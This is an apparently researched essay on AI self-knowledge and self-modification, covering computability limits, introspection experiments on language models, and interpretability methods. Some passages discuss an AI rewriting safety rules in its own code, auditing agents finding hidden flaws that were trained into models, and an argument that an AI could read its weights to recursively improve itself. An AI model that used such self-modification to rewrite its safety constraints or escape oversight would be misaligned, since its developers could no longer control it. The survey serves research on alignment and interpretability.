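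Shortcuts exist for particular programs, but none works for all of them. Von Neumann said in his lecture that Turing had shown one can build an automaton that does anything an automaton can do, but not one that predicts the behavior of every automaton. Rice's theorem extends this to properties of what programs compute. If some programs have a given property and others don't, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

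Kleene's recursion theorem gives a short proof that no checker can always tell whether a program sorts lists correctly. Suppose such a checker existed. The theorem would let a programmer write a program that rebuilds its own text and runs the checker on it. The program then prints nothing if the verdict is "sorts correctly", and sorts the list if the verdict is "does not sort correctly". The verdict is wrong in either case, so there can be no such checker.

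An AI that rewrites itself therefore has no general test for whether an arbitrary rewrite will behave as intended. A related result, Löb's theorem, limits what a system can prove about its own reliability. But human programmers work under the same restriction and have improved software for decades. They mostly choose changes whose effects they can follow, such as replacing x + x with 2 × x, and avoid those they can't judge. They can also run tests to answer a narrower question, such as whether the new version gives the right answers to a thousand test cases within a minute. Zhang and colleagues get around Rice's theorem in the same way, by judging only the first T steps of behavior.

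### Running a copy

An AI with access to its own files and enough hardware can start a second copy of itself on another computer and give it a task, instead of simulating itself step by step. The copy runs at full speed, and it doesn't create a nest of simulations because it works on the task and not on a model of the original. The AI can also change one part of the copy and rerun the task. If the AI is a language model, it would have to use the same random numbers in both runs, since the software picks tokens partly by chance.

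A copy on the same kind of hardware takes as long to do a task as the original would, and the results cover only the tasks that the AI tried. But predicting behavior this way takes much less computation than self-simulation.

A full description, a reliable prediction and a short explanation are different things, and it is possible to have any of them without the others:

| | Full description? | Can predict what happens? | Short explanation? |
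|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who knows the rule for a 64-disc Towers of Hanoi | No, the list of moves is too long to write out | Yes, for any chosen move | Yes |
| A physicist watching ocean waves | No | Not for a particular wave | Yes |
| Someone who has known a friend for thirty years | No | Often | In part |
| An engineer with the weights of a language model | Yes | Yes, by running the model | In small part |

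Quines and Kleene's theorem show that a system can have a full description of itself. Self-simulation and Rice's theorem concern prediction, whereas Premise 3 is mainly about explanation. The theorems don't settle whether a short explanation of a mind exists. If one does, finding it is no harder in principle for the mind itself than for somebody else.

### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues, in their preprint of July 2026, argue that a certain kind of self-knowledge separates self-improvement that lasts from self-improvement that stalls. They begin with the bounded self-simulator f_T and add an evaluator, V, and a modifier, M:

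next version = M(V(f_T(current version)))

The program simulates its own text for up to T steps, V assesses the record of the simulation, and M uses the assessment to write a new version. The new version then does the same. If V accepts only proven improvements, the program is equivalent to a Gödel machine, an earlier design for a self-rewriting program.

Their completeness theorem shows that such a program can eventually turn into any other program, and can rewrite every part of itself along the way, including the parts that do the rewriting. The proof doesn't establish unlimited self-improvement, because it uses an evaluator that accepts everything. The modifier goes through all possible strings of symbols, shortest first, until it has stored the text of the target program, and a last step installs it. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are 10^40 strings just 20 symbols long. The theorem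 shows that the program can turn into a better one, but it gives no practical way to find or recognize that better program.

The theorem matters for safety because a program that can rewrite every part of itself can also rewrite any safety rule in its own text. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a rule can be guaranteed only if it is kept outside the program, where the program cannot change it.

The necessity theorem concerns a system that can make any edit it chooses to any part of itself, leave the rest unchanged, and still have this ability afterwards. Zhang and colleagues assume that the system works out its own edits and that nobody gives it its own text. They consider the edit that changes nothing, which requires the system to produce its whole text. A finite text cannot contain a complete literal copy of itself and anything else, so the system must rebuild the text from a stored description,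 as a quine does.

From this they propose the introspection threshold conjecture: in their formal model, a system can keep modifying itself recursively only if it starts with this architecture. They compare the threshold to von Neumann's critical size and judge that nobody has shown today's language models to be above it. They acknowledge that a system above the threshold might still fail to improve, and they have no scale for measuring how close a system is to it.

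The theorem covers less than the conjecture's name suggests. An AI agent on an ordinary computer can open the files that contain its scaffold and, if it has permission, its weights and training recipe. Zhang and colleagues accept that a system that gets its code from outside doesn't need the quine's architecture, but they don't count such a system as autonomous. That is a reasonable use of the word, but the argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't require this kind of autonomy. An agent that relies on outside files can still do its own reprogramming, though losing access to them would be a serious problem for it.

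An AI also doesn't need complete self-modification. In the formal model, the system writes out the whole next version at every step, so even an empty edit requires the whole text. A text editor, however, can change one line in a million-line file and leave the others where they are. An AI could repair its scaffold in the same way, one function at a time, testing each change on a copy. Over many edits, it might replace the entire scaffold without ever viewing all of it at once.

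Zhang and colleagues also count random mutation among the systems that degenerate. Mutation alone usually does damage, but in von Neumann's design, random changes combined with selection can lead to more complex machines. Natural selection also produced the human brain without any organism planning its own mutations. A real AI might therefore keep improving itself without ever meeting the theorem's conditions.

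### Printing a trillion weights

One reason Zhang and colleagues doubt that language models have complete access to themselves is that the weights far exceed the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and a context window of a million tokens. Writing out a weight such as −0.01734 takes several tokens, and at five tokens per weight, a full printout would fill five million context windows. One copy of the model producing 100 tokens a second would need almost 1,600 years to write it, though 10,000 copies could split the work and finish in about two months.

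The model would gain little by reading every weight itself. At two bytes per weight, the file is two terabytes, and an ordinary program that reads five gigabytes a second can read it in under seven minutes. The model could write such a program and look only at the results, such as which layers contain the largest weights. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that an adequate self-description need not list every weight.

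The size of the printout is also a poor guide to whether anyone could understand the network. A multiplication table for the whole numbers from one to a million has a trillion entries, and anyone who can multiply understands all of them. A record of a trillion coin tosses is just as long but contains no rule to discover. A language model's weights probably fall somewhere between the two, because the model has learned rules of grammar that apply to millions of sentences, but also facts that follow no rule, such as people's birthdays.

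Von Neumann suspected that some abilities have no short explanation. People recognize a triangle whether it is large or small, and even when its sides are curved or only its corners are marked. Each case is easy to describe, but the list keeps growing, and triangles are a tiny fraction of the likenesses people can see. He thought there might be no simpler description of visual likeness than one of the visual part of the brain, which he estimated to have two billion switching elements. If some of a network's abilities are like this, even a more intelligent AI would not find a short explanation of them. But if it could locate the parts responsible, it could still copy them and test what happens when it changes them.

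## What language models can report about their own processing

People learn a good deal about their own minds without seeing a brain scan. A language model might likewise be able to get information about its internal states in a way that an outside observer can't, which researchers call introspection. If so, it could skip much of the work of reading its weights to find out what its network is doing.

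The obvious way to test for introspection is to ask a model how it did something and compare its answer with what the network did. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. Two processes ran in parallel. One estimated the sum at somewhere near 92, while the other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they produced 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

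Other models also add by methods that aren't taught in school. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark examined three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers along a helix, a curve like the thread of a screw. A helix climbs as it turns, so a point on it can record both a number's size and its place in a repeating cycle, such as its last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by combining rotations, as on a clock face. On a dial with ten positions 36 degrees apart, 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. The sum is 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180, which lands on position 5, the last digit of 15.

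### Where a self-description comes from

Haiku's account of its addition most likely came from its training text, which contains many explanations of carrying the one. A model's true statements about itself can also come from training. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that a model may correctly call itself a transformer-based language model (the transformer is the standard network design) because its developers trained it to, without the model inspecting its own workings. A model can also draw conclusions from what it has already written. If its last three paragraphs repeatedly mention the sea, it can say that it seems preoccupied with the sea, but any reader could infer the same from the text.

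A researcher can test whether a report depends on real access to an internal state by changing that state while keeping the training and the visible text the same. If the report changes to match, the information must have come from inside the network.

Lindsey adds that the model should detect the state before it speaks about it. Suppose an experimenter asks a model what it is thinking about, and stimulates the network so that it tends to produce the word "love". The model may begin with "I am thinking about" and then continue with "love" because that is the most likely word. The answer would be correct even though the model hadn't detected the state.

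Another test, which needs no access to the network, compares how well a model and a second model predict the first model's behavior when both have the same evidence about it. If the first model has privileged access to itself, it should predict better than the second, even if the second is more capable.

### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues ran this second test in *Looking Inward* (2024). In one kind of question, they gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "Near the summits of Mount", and asked what the second character of its continuation would be. A model that would write "Fuji" should answer "u". The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

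At first the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on 30,000 examples of its own behavior. For each one, they also fine-tuned a second model on as many examples of the first model's behavior, then tested both on sets of prompts that neither had seen in training. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o and a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights.

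| Model to predict | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other could, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More data didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

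Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behavior by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The examples included no questions about how GPT-4o would behave. Afterwards, its predictions about itself matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time, which suggests that it was not just repeating memorized facts about itself.

The models couldn't predict features of long answers, such as the tone of a movie review they would write or the name of the main character in a story. GPT-4o was also slightly better (76.5%) than Llama itself (74.5%) at predicting whether Llama would change its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?"

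Binder and colleagues suggest that a model simulates itself by working out, within a single pass through its layers, what it would write and then identifying the second letter. That would explain why it fails when the answer is long. But self-simulation predicts what the model would do without explaining why, and as Binder and colleagues acknowledge, anyone could find that out by running the model.

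Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, questioned whether the comparison was fair. Llama and GPT-4o come from different companies and were trained differently, so Llama may predict itself better than GPT-4o does simply because the two models are so different. A fairer test would compare a model's predictions about itself with those of a near-copy.

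Song and colleagues tested 21 open models, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights, and did not fine-tune them. Some of the models differed only in the random numbers from which their training started. The test used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model's preference shows directly in the probabilities that it gives to the two sentences:

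direct preference = log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)

Song and colleagues also asked each model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favored one answer. If models can introspect, a model's answers should match its own probabilities more closely than those of a near-copy.

They found no such advantage. For the 294 pairs on which the models disagreed enough to be informative, the correlation between stated and direct preferences was never above 0.25, even within a single model (perfect agreement would be 1). A model's answers agreed with a near-copy's probabilities about as well as with its own. In a second experiment, models chose between two possible next words in 4,000 passages, and being the same model again brought no benefit. The models judged grammar well by both measures, so misunderstanding the questions can't be the whole explanation.

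Song and colleagues accept that larger commercial models might do better. Models may also need training before they consult something inside themselves. Repeating Binder and colleagues' training, but comparing each model with near-copies of itself, would help settle the matter.

*Privileged self-access* has been tested on a simpler property too.

 

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a test with temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. A model writes a sentence and judges whether its temperature was high or low, and other models judge the same sentence. According to Zhang and colleagues, models were no more accurate about themselves than about each other. This is unsurprising because the software applies the temperature after the network has finished its calculation, so every model has to judge from the text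 alone.

After fine-tuning, a model can also accurately describe some of the behavior it has learned. Betley and colleagues, in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), fine-tuned models on code with security flaws, using examples that never mentioned the flaws. When the researchers asked about the code, the models said it was insecure. Other fine-tuned models could describe how willing they were to take risks. Song and colleagues suggest that the original training text may already have linked insecure code with statements about writing dangerous code, in which case the models didn't need access to their own internal processing to answer. Either way, the models described their tendencies, which a careful tester could also discover, and not how their networks produce them.

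### Injecting a concept

Lindsey, at Anthropic, tested this more directly by changing a model's internal states. As a network processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations, which, unlike the weights, change with every token. Lindsey recorded the model's activations as it was about to answer "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for many other words, which left a pattern that stands for bread. He then added such patterns to the activations during a different conversation, in which he had told the model that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one.

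Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and in the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. It never claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one, although that result is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before using the word for the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the concept from its own output.

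Lindsey tested two other explanations for the model's apparent detections. The injected patterns might simply have made the model more likely to say yes, so he injected them while it answered unrelated questions to which the right answer was no. It did not say yes more often. A pattern for bread might also have made the model more likely to mention bread, which it could do by claiming to detect the pattern. In another version, he therefore invited the model to discuss any concept if it detected nothing. It still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

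Most of the time, however, the model did not detect the injection. Once, after Lindsey injected "ocean", it denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection. Even in successful trials, the model often added unverifiable details about how the thought felt.

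A model may also detect a disturbance without being able to identify it. When Lindsey injected strong random patterns, Opus 4.1 reported something in 9 of 100 trials, but the words it named followed no discernible pattern. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up, therefore scores detecting an injection and naming it separately.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into the conversation as if the model had said it. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. But when he also added the pattern for bread to the model's activations from just before the word, the model accepted it as intentional. The model was evidently using its earlier activations to judge what it had meant to say. Anyone who can alter those activations can therefore give it a false record of its intentions.

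### The part that a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked which of a network's activations its reports can draw on. For each layer, they measured how a tiny change in the activations would affect what the model says, either in the next token or later on, and averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts. This gives a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. Leaving out a rescaling step, the calculation is

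scores = W × J × h

Here h is the list of activations at one layer and position. J is a table of numbers that records how changes at that layer affect the final layer on average, and W turns the final layer's numbers into a score for each token. The highest-scoring tokens are words the model is ready to output if they become relevant. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the J-lens. Their term "J-space" refers to the part of the activations that a small number of patterns, each corresponding to a word, can account for, usually at most 25 at a time.

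One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The J-lens showed "spider" in the model's middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. In a larger set of such two-step questions, replacing the unstated middle step produced the answer that matched the replacement in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

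The J-space accounts for only 6–7% of the variance in the pattern for a typical concept, yet it largely determines what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues had the model think of an item in some category, such as a sport, and then name it. When they swapped the J-space part of the item's pattern for that of another item, the new item appeared among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest of the pattern did this in only 5%.

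Another experiment shows how much a network can do without the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the J-space pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read various questions.

| Task | Usual answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in this language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
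| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts the passage | Yes | Yes |

The network still had the information that the passage was in Spanish, since it kept writing in Spanish. But it no longer used that information to answer questions about the passage's language.

Some information enters the J-space only when a question calls for it. The model can continue a text and break its lines at about the right length without a character count appearing in the J-space. If someone asks how long a line is, the count appears there and the model can state it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this automatic processing with the brain circuits that adjust a person's posture while she reads.

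Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit by a different method. They showed models sentences labeled according to one chosen aspect of the network's activity, then tested whether the models could label new sentences correctly. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of the results, models could monitor only a small part of their internal activity.

The evidence on the J-space comes mainly from Anthropic's models. *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. This is a useful check on the method, but it doesn't test how well the percentages apply to other models.

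The J-lens also helps explain why a model might describe its arithmetic badly. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 49, and the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers. A model could use this information to report truthfully that it reached 21 first. But the lens shows only the results. It doesn't show how the network got 21 from 4 and 17, and Haiku misdescribed that kind of step.

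### From a report to a repair

Suppose a model is asked how many legs an animal that spins webs has, and it answers six. If it could also report that it had identified the animal as an ant, a researcher would know that it had probably chosen the wrong animal, rather than gotten the number of legs on a spider wrong. She could then look for the fault in fewer places, or add training examples about which animals spin webs. An AI working on a copy of itself could do the same.

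The researcher could not tell from the report which weights to change. It describes activations, but the fault lies in the weights, and many weights in many layers help to produce the concept of a spider. A list of concepts such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" may not even show how the network is using them together. To trace a concept back to particular weights, she needs methods that examine the network from outside.

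Introspective reports are also least informative about automatic processing, such as parsing a sentence or adding two digits. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest J-space patterns across many layers, the model's scores on multiple-choice questions and sentiment judgments hardly changed, while its accuracy on two-step questions fell nearly to zero. So reports would help most with deliberate reasoning, where a model can often write out its steps anyway.

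Researchers have also trained models to describe activations in full sentences. One approach trains a model to answer questions about a set of activations. Another has a model turn activations into text, then reconstruct the activations from that text. Gurnee and colleagues note that such methods can express relationships the J-lens cannot, but require more resources and are more likely to produce made-up details. An AI that relied on these descriptions would still have to test them, for example by changing the activations and checking whether its behavior changed as the descriptions implied.

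An accurate report on its own processing doesn't give a model control over that processing. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained models to detect injected patterns, but the models still failed to resist the patterns' influence.

A model's reports can guide a change without anyone finding the right weights first. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. They chose what the model should be ready to say, and the training program worked out which weights to adjust. The model's behavior also improved in uninterrupted conversations, and words such as "honest" appeared in its J-space. When the researchers suppressed these concepts, much of the improvement disappeared.

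## Reading a trained network with outside tools

An AI with a copy of its own weights can study the copy as a human researcher would, using ordinary programs to record its activity, alter it and run it again. The AI doesn't need introspection to do this, and it could use any tool that human researchers develop. How much it could learn depends on how good those tools are and how much of the work it can do itself.

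### More features than neurons

A neuron computes one of the numbers in a layer's list of activations. In language models, most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a reader can't simply label each neuron with one thing, such as French text or dates, which would be the simplest way to read a network.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied a likely reason, called superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has numbers to store them in. A feature is roughly a property of the input, such as being in French.

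Suppose a tiny network has to store the strength of two features, x₁ for French and x₂ for dates, in a single number h and then recover both:

h = x₁ − x₂

recovered x₁ = ReLU(h)

recovered x₂ = ReLU(−h)

ReLU is a standard operation that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero.

| French (x₁) | Dates (x₂) | Stored number (h) | Recovered x₁ | Recovered x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
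| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The network recovers either feature perfectly when it occurs alone, but fails when both occur together. If each feature independently appears in 1% of texts, both appear in only one text in 10,000. Failing on those texts is better than never storing one of the features, so training favors superposition. But someone who reads h = 0.3 can't tell whether the text is faintly French or strongly French with a date in it.

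Elhage and colleagues also trained small networks to store five features in two numbers. When the features were nearly always present, the networks stored the two most important ones and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, they stored all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighboring arrows are 72 degrees apart, so if they have length 1, a feature at full strength makes each neighbor seem present at a strength of 0.31 (cos 72°). The network can subtract 0.31 from every reading to remove this false signal, but then a true reading of 1 shrinks to 0.69. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of later work, describes the same trade-off.

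A list of n numbers can hold only n arrows at exact right angles to each other, but the number of arrows that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. Reading the features back gets harder as more of them are active at once. According to the survey, a single linear formula can recover every combination only if the width of the layer grows almost as fast as the square of the number of active features. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is unclear how much of what they saw in toy networks applies to real ones.

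### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train to undo superposition. It takes in the list of activations x from one layer of the model and converts it into a much longer list of feature strengths, f, most of which are zero. Then it tries to rebuild the original list from them:

f = ReLU(E × x + e)

rebuilt x = D × f + d

Training adjusts the tables E and D and the lists e and d to make the following quantity small (leaving out a scaling factor):

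(rebuilt x − x)² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The first part rewards accuracy, and the second rewards using few features. The researcher sets λ to balance the two. In the example with French and dates, a good sparse autoencoder would learn one feature for positive values of h and another for negative values. It would still fail on the last row of the table, because the stored number no longer holds the information.

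The output is a dictionary of features and, for each token, a short list of the active ones. A person or an AI then labels each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied this method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Their largest dictionary had 34 million features. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder had been given only text. Others responded to errors in code or to deception. When the researchers strengthened a feature, the model's behavior changed in ways that fit the feature's label.

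Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. That figure covers only one layer's activations, and the model's behavior may depend heavily on the variance left unexplained. The dictionary was also less complete than its size suggests, since about 65% of its features never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving around 12 million in use. Even a perfect dictionary would list the features without showing how they interact.

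### Circuit tracing

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) study how a network's parts connect by replacing some of the network with a version that is easier to read. Each layer of a transformer has an attention stage, which moves information between tokens, and a block of neurons, which processes the information at each token. The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate the neuron blocks. Each of its features reads the activations at one layer and helps predict the output of the neuron blocks in that layer and all later ones.

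To explain how the model chose a particular word, they then do the following:

1. They run the model on the prompt and record where its attention went and which features were active.
2. They put the features in place of the neuron blocks, keep the recorded attention fixed, and add whatever the features got wrong as "error nodes", so that the final output matches the original exactly.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later feature and to the output. With attention fixed, these contributions simply add up.
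4. They delete the features and connections that matter least. This typically removes nine-tenths of the features and about 20% of the behavior explained.
5. They group similar features by hand and label the groups.
6. They suppress or swap groups of features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the diagram predicts.

The last step, causal intervention, is necessary because the diagram describes the replacement, which may get the same answer in a different way from the original network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method to find Claude 3.5 Haiku's two parallel processes for adding 36 and 59. In another example, Haiku wrote "Austin" to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram led from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. Suppressing the Dallas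 features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the ones for naming a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

The method can also reveal planning that isn't apparent from the output. Haiku wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line, and changing them there changed the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues found such planning in about half of the poems they examined.

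How much of a network's behavior these diagrams account for depends on the measure:

| Measure | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How often the replacement, without error nodes, picks the same next token | A small 18-layer model | 50% |
| Error in imitating the neuron blocks | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
| Influence on the output that runs through features all the way (a representative prompt) | The 18-layer model | 61% |
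| Direct inputs to important features that are explained (the same prompt) | The 18-layer model | 80% |
| Prompts for which the diagram gave satisfying insight | Claude 3.5 Haiku | About a quarter |

The 50% comes from prompts on which the model was right but not very confident, so easy words did not inflate it. The last figure is the researchers' rough estimate. They say that even their successful diagrams capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

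*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports scores of 0.617 and 0.902 on the two measures of influence, averaged over 100 prompts. The new design made modest gains of 0.04 and 0.008 over an otherwise similar one without cross-layer selection. These scores can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, because they come from a different test.

Many of the failures come from keeping attention fixed. Given a passage that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The diagram shows that it wrote "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier, but leaves out the interesting part, which is how the model came to look for the word that had followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the diagram likewise shows that the model chose B because B was marked as correct, but not how it identified 1945 as the right year.

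Other failures come from the features themselves. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them, because the transcoder had split "say during" into many narrower features. The predicted effects of an intervention also point in roughly the right direction one layer later, but the errors grow with each further layer. An AI planning to alter itself would need to know about those distant effects.

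### Modular addition, a network that people can read

Researchers have gone much further with small networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorized those but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, it quickly learned to answer nearly all the others correctly. Researchers call such delayed learning grokking.

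The network had learned to add by rotation, as Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that larger models do. It turns each number a into an angle, w × a, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how far each step goes around the circle. It stores the sine and cosine of that angle, does the same for b, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

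sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For every possible answer c, the network then computes cos(w(a + b − c)). This equals 1, its highest value, when c is the right answer.

If the network used a single value of k, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. With k = 14, for example, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five values, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the results. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is 8 too high scores about 1.4.

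Nanda and colleagues tested this account and found that the formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. When they replaced the outputs with the formula's, the error on new pairs fell by about 80%, so the remaining 5% was mostly noise. Removing any of the five frequencies made the network perform much worse, and removing all the others improved its performance.

A programmer who understood this could replace the network's more than 200,000 weights with one line of Python:

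```
def add(a, b): return (a + b) % 113
```

The line is shorter, faster and always right. But the programmer could have written it without examining the network, because Nanda and colleagues had chosen the task. Reading the weights showed how the network added, but it didn't provide a better way to add. Reading weights would be far more useful for an ability that people can't already program, such as judging whether an argument is convincing, but in those cases nobody knows in advance what sort of algorithm to look for.

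Even on small problems, researchers need the right mathematical idea to understand a network. Networks that learn to multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use a messy method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the method looked messy because the analysis used mathematics suited to adding the numbers themselves. The networks turn multiplication into addition by adding exponents, as a slide rule does. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Once the analysis used these exponents, the weights showed a simple pattern.

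Findings about one network may not apply to another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings led to different circuits for the same task, though it proposes a common algorithm behind them. An AI that retrained itself might have to repeat part of the analysis. Nanda and colleagues say their analysis took a great deal of manual work and that analyzing larger models would probably require automation.

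### How much of this AI systems can do

Labeling is the easiest part to automate. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) used GPT-4 to describe each of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. GPT-4 then used each description to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each token of a text, and a program scored the description by comparing the predictions with the real responses. Only just over 1,000 descriptions, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more, where 1 is perfect.

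Features are easier to describe than neurons because a feature is less likely to respond to unrelated things. Templeton and colleagues picked a few features that were easy to interpret and had Claude 3 Opus rate, from 0 to 3, how well each feature's description fitted the texts that activated it. They found that newer models rated more accurately than older ones.

A label can fit the texts that activate a feature and still be wrong about what the feature computes. Ameisen and colleagues first labeled one feature "the sum ends in 5". When they tested it on every pair of numbers up to 99, they found that it responded to adding a 6 and a 9, which is an earlier step in the calculation. They caught the mistake because arithmetic can be checked exhaustively. Nobody can list every possible input for a feature connected with refusing a request, so an AI that labeled its own features would make mistakes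 that are much harder to catch.

Ameisen and colleagues grouped features by hand, but this step is also becoming automatic. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a method that clusters the features in a diagram and proposes labels for the clusters, though people still have to decide whether the clusters make sense.

AI agents can take on a whole investigation. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic gave an agent a model with a hidden flaw that researchers had trained into it. The agent could talk to the model and use a sparse autoencoder to look inside it. It identified the flaw in 13% of single investigations, and in 42% when another agent combined the findings of many investigations. Finding a flaw is easier than explaining how the weights produce it, and an agent may find one just by asking the right questions.

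Another approach skips features and trains one model to answer questions about another's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues tested this in *Activation Oracles* (2025). The best of these trained models matched or beat earlier methods of looking inside a model on all four main tests, and were the best method of any kind on three. They could recover facts that fine-tuning had put into a model, even when those facts weren't in the prompt. Their answers still need checking and don't show which weights are responsible.

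None of these systems takes an unfamiliar large network and returns a working program. Barez (2026) writes in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* that current methods "rarely connect understanding to action". He proposes a system that would take a question about a model's behavior, find the cause inside the network and correct it, and he lists eight research questions that must be answered first.

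### From reading to rewriting

If AI systems did get good at this work, they might use it to improve themselves. *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide*, a 2023 LessWrong post, makes this argument. An AI studies its weights until it can write down the algorithms they carry out. It replaces some or all of the network with ordinary code, which is far easier to reason about, and then improves the code. Because it no longer needs a huge training run for each improvement, neither the cost of training nor a shortage of data would slow it down. In effect, it would have turned itself into Yudkowsky's seed AI. The post therefore proposes that developers never let an AI examine its own weights.

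One objection, based on superposition, is that if a network behaves like a noisy version of a much larger one, anyone reading it has to interpret the larger one. An AI that built a bigger model to do the reading would need a still bigger one to read that model, and so on.

But the AI only has to understand itself, not every tool it uses, and it doesn't have to keep the whole analysis in its activations. The dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has far more entries than there are numbers in the layer it describes, but a researcher can look up a few at a time. External storage gets around this problem, as it did Hayek's. The computing power needed for the analysis is a real obstacle, but not a logical one.

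The post also says that the AI wouldn't have to understand all of itself, because it could convert the parts it understood and leave the rest as a network. This is plausible, though the gain depends on which part is converted. If arithmetic takes up 1% of a model's computation, replacing it with code that runs instantly saves at most 1%. It may save nothing at first, because in a network with superposition the same weights also do other jobs, so the model would still have to use them.

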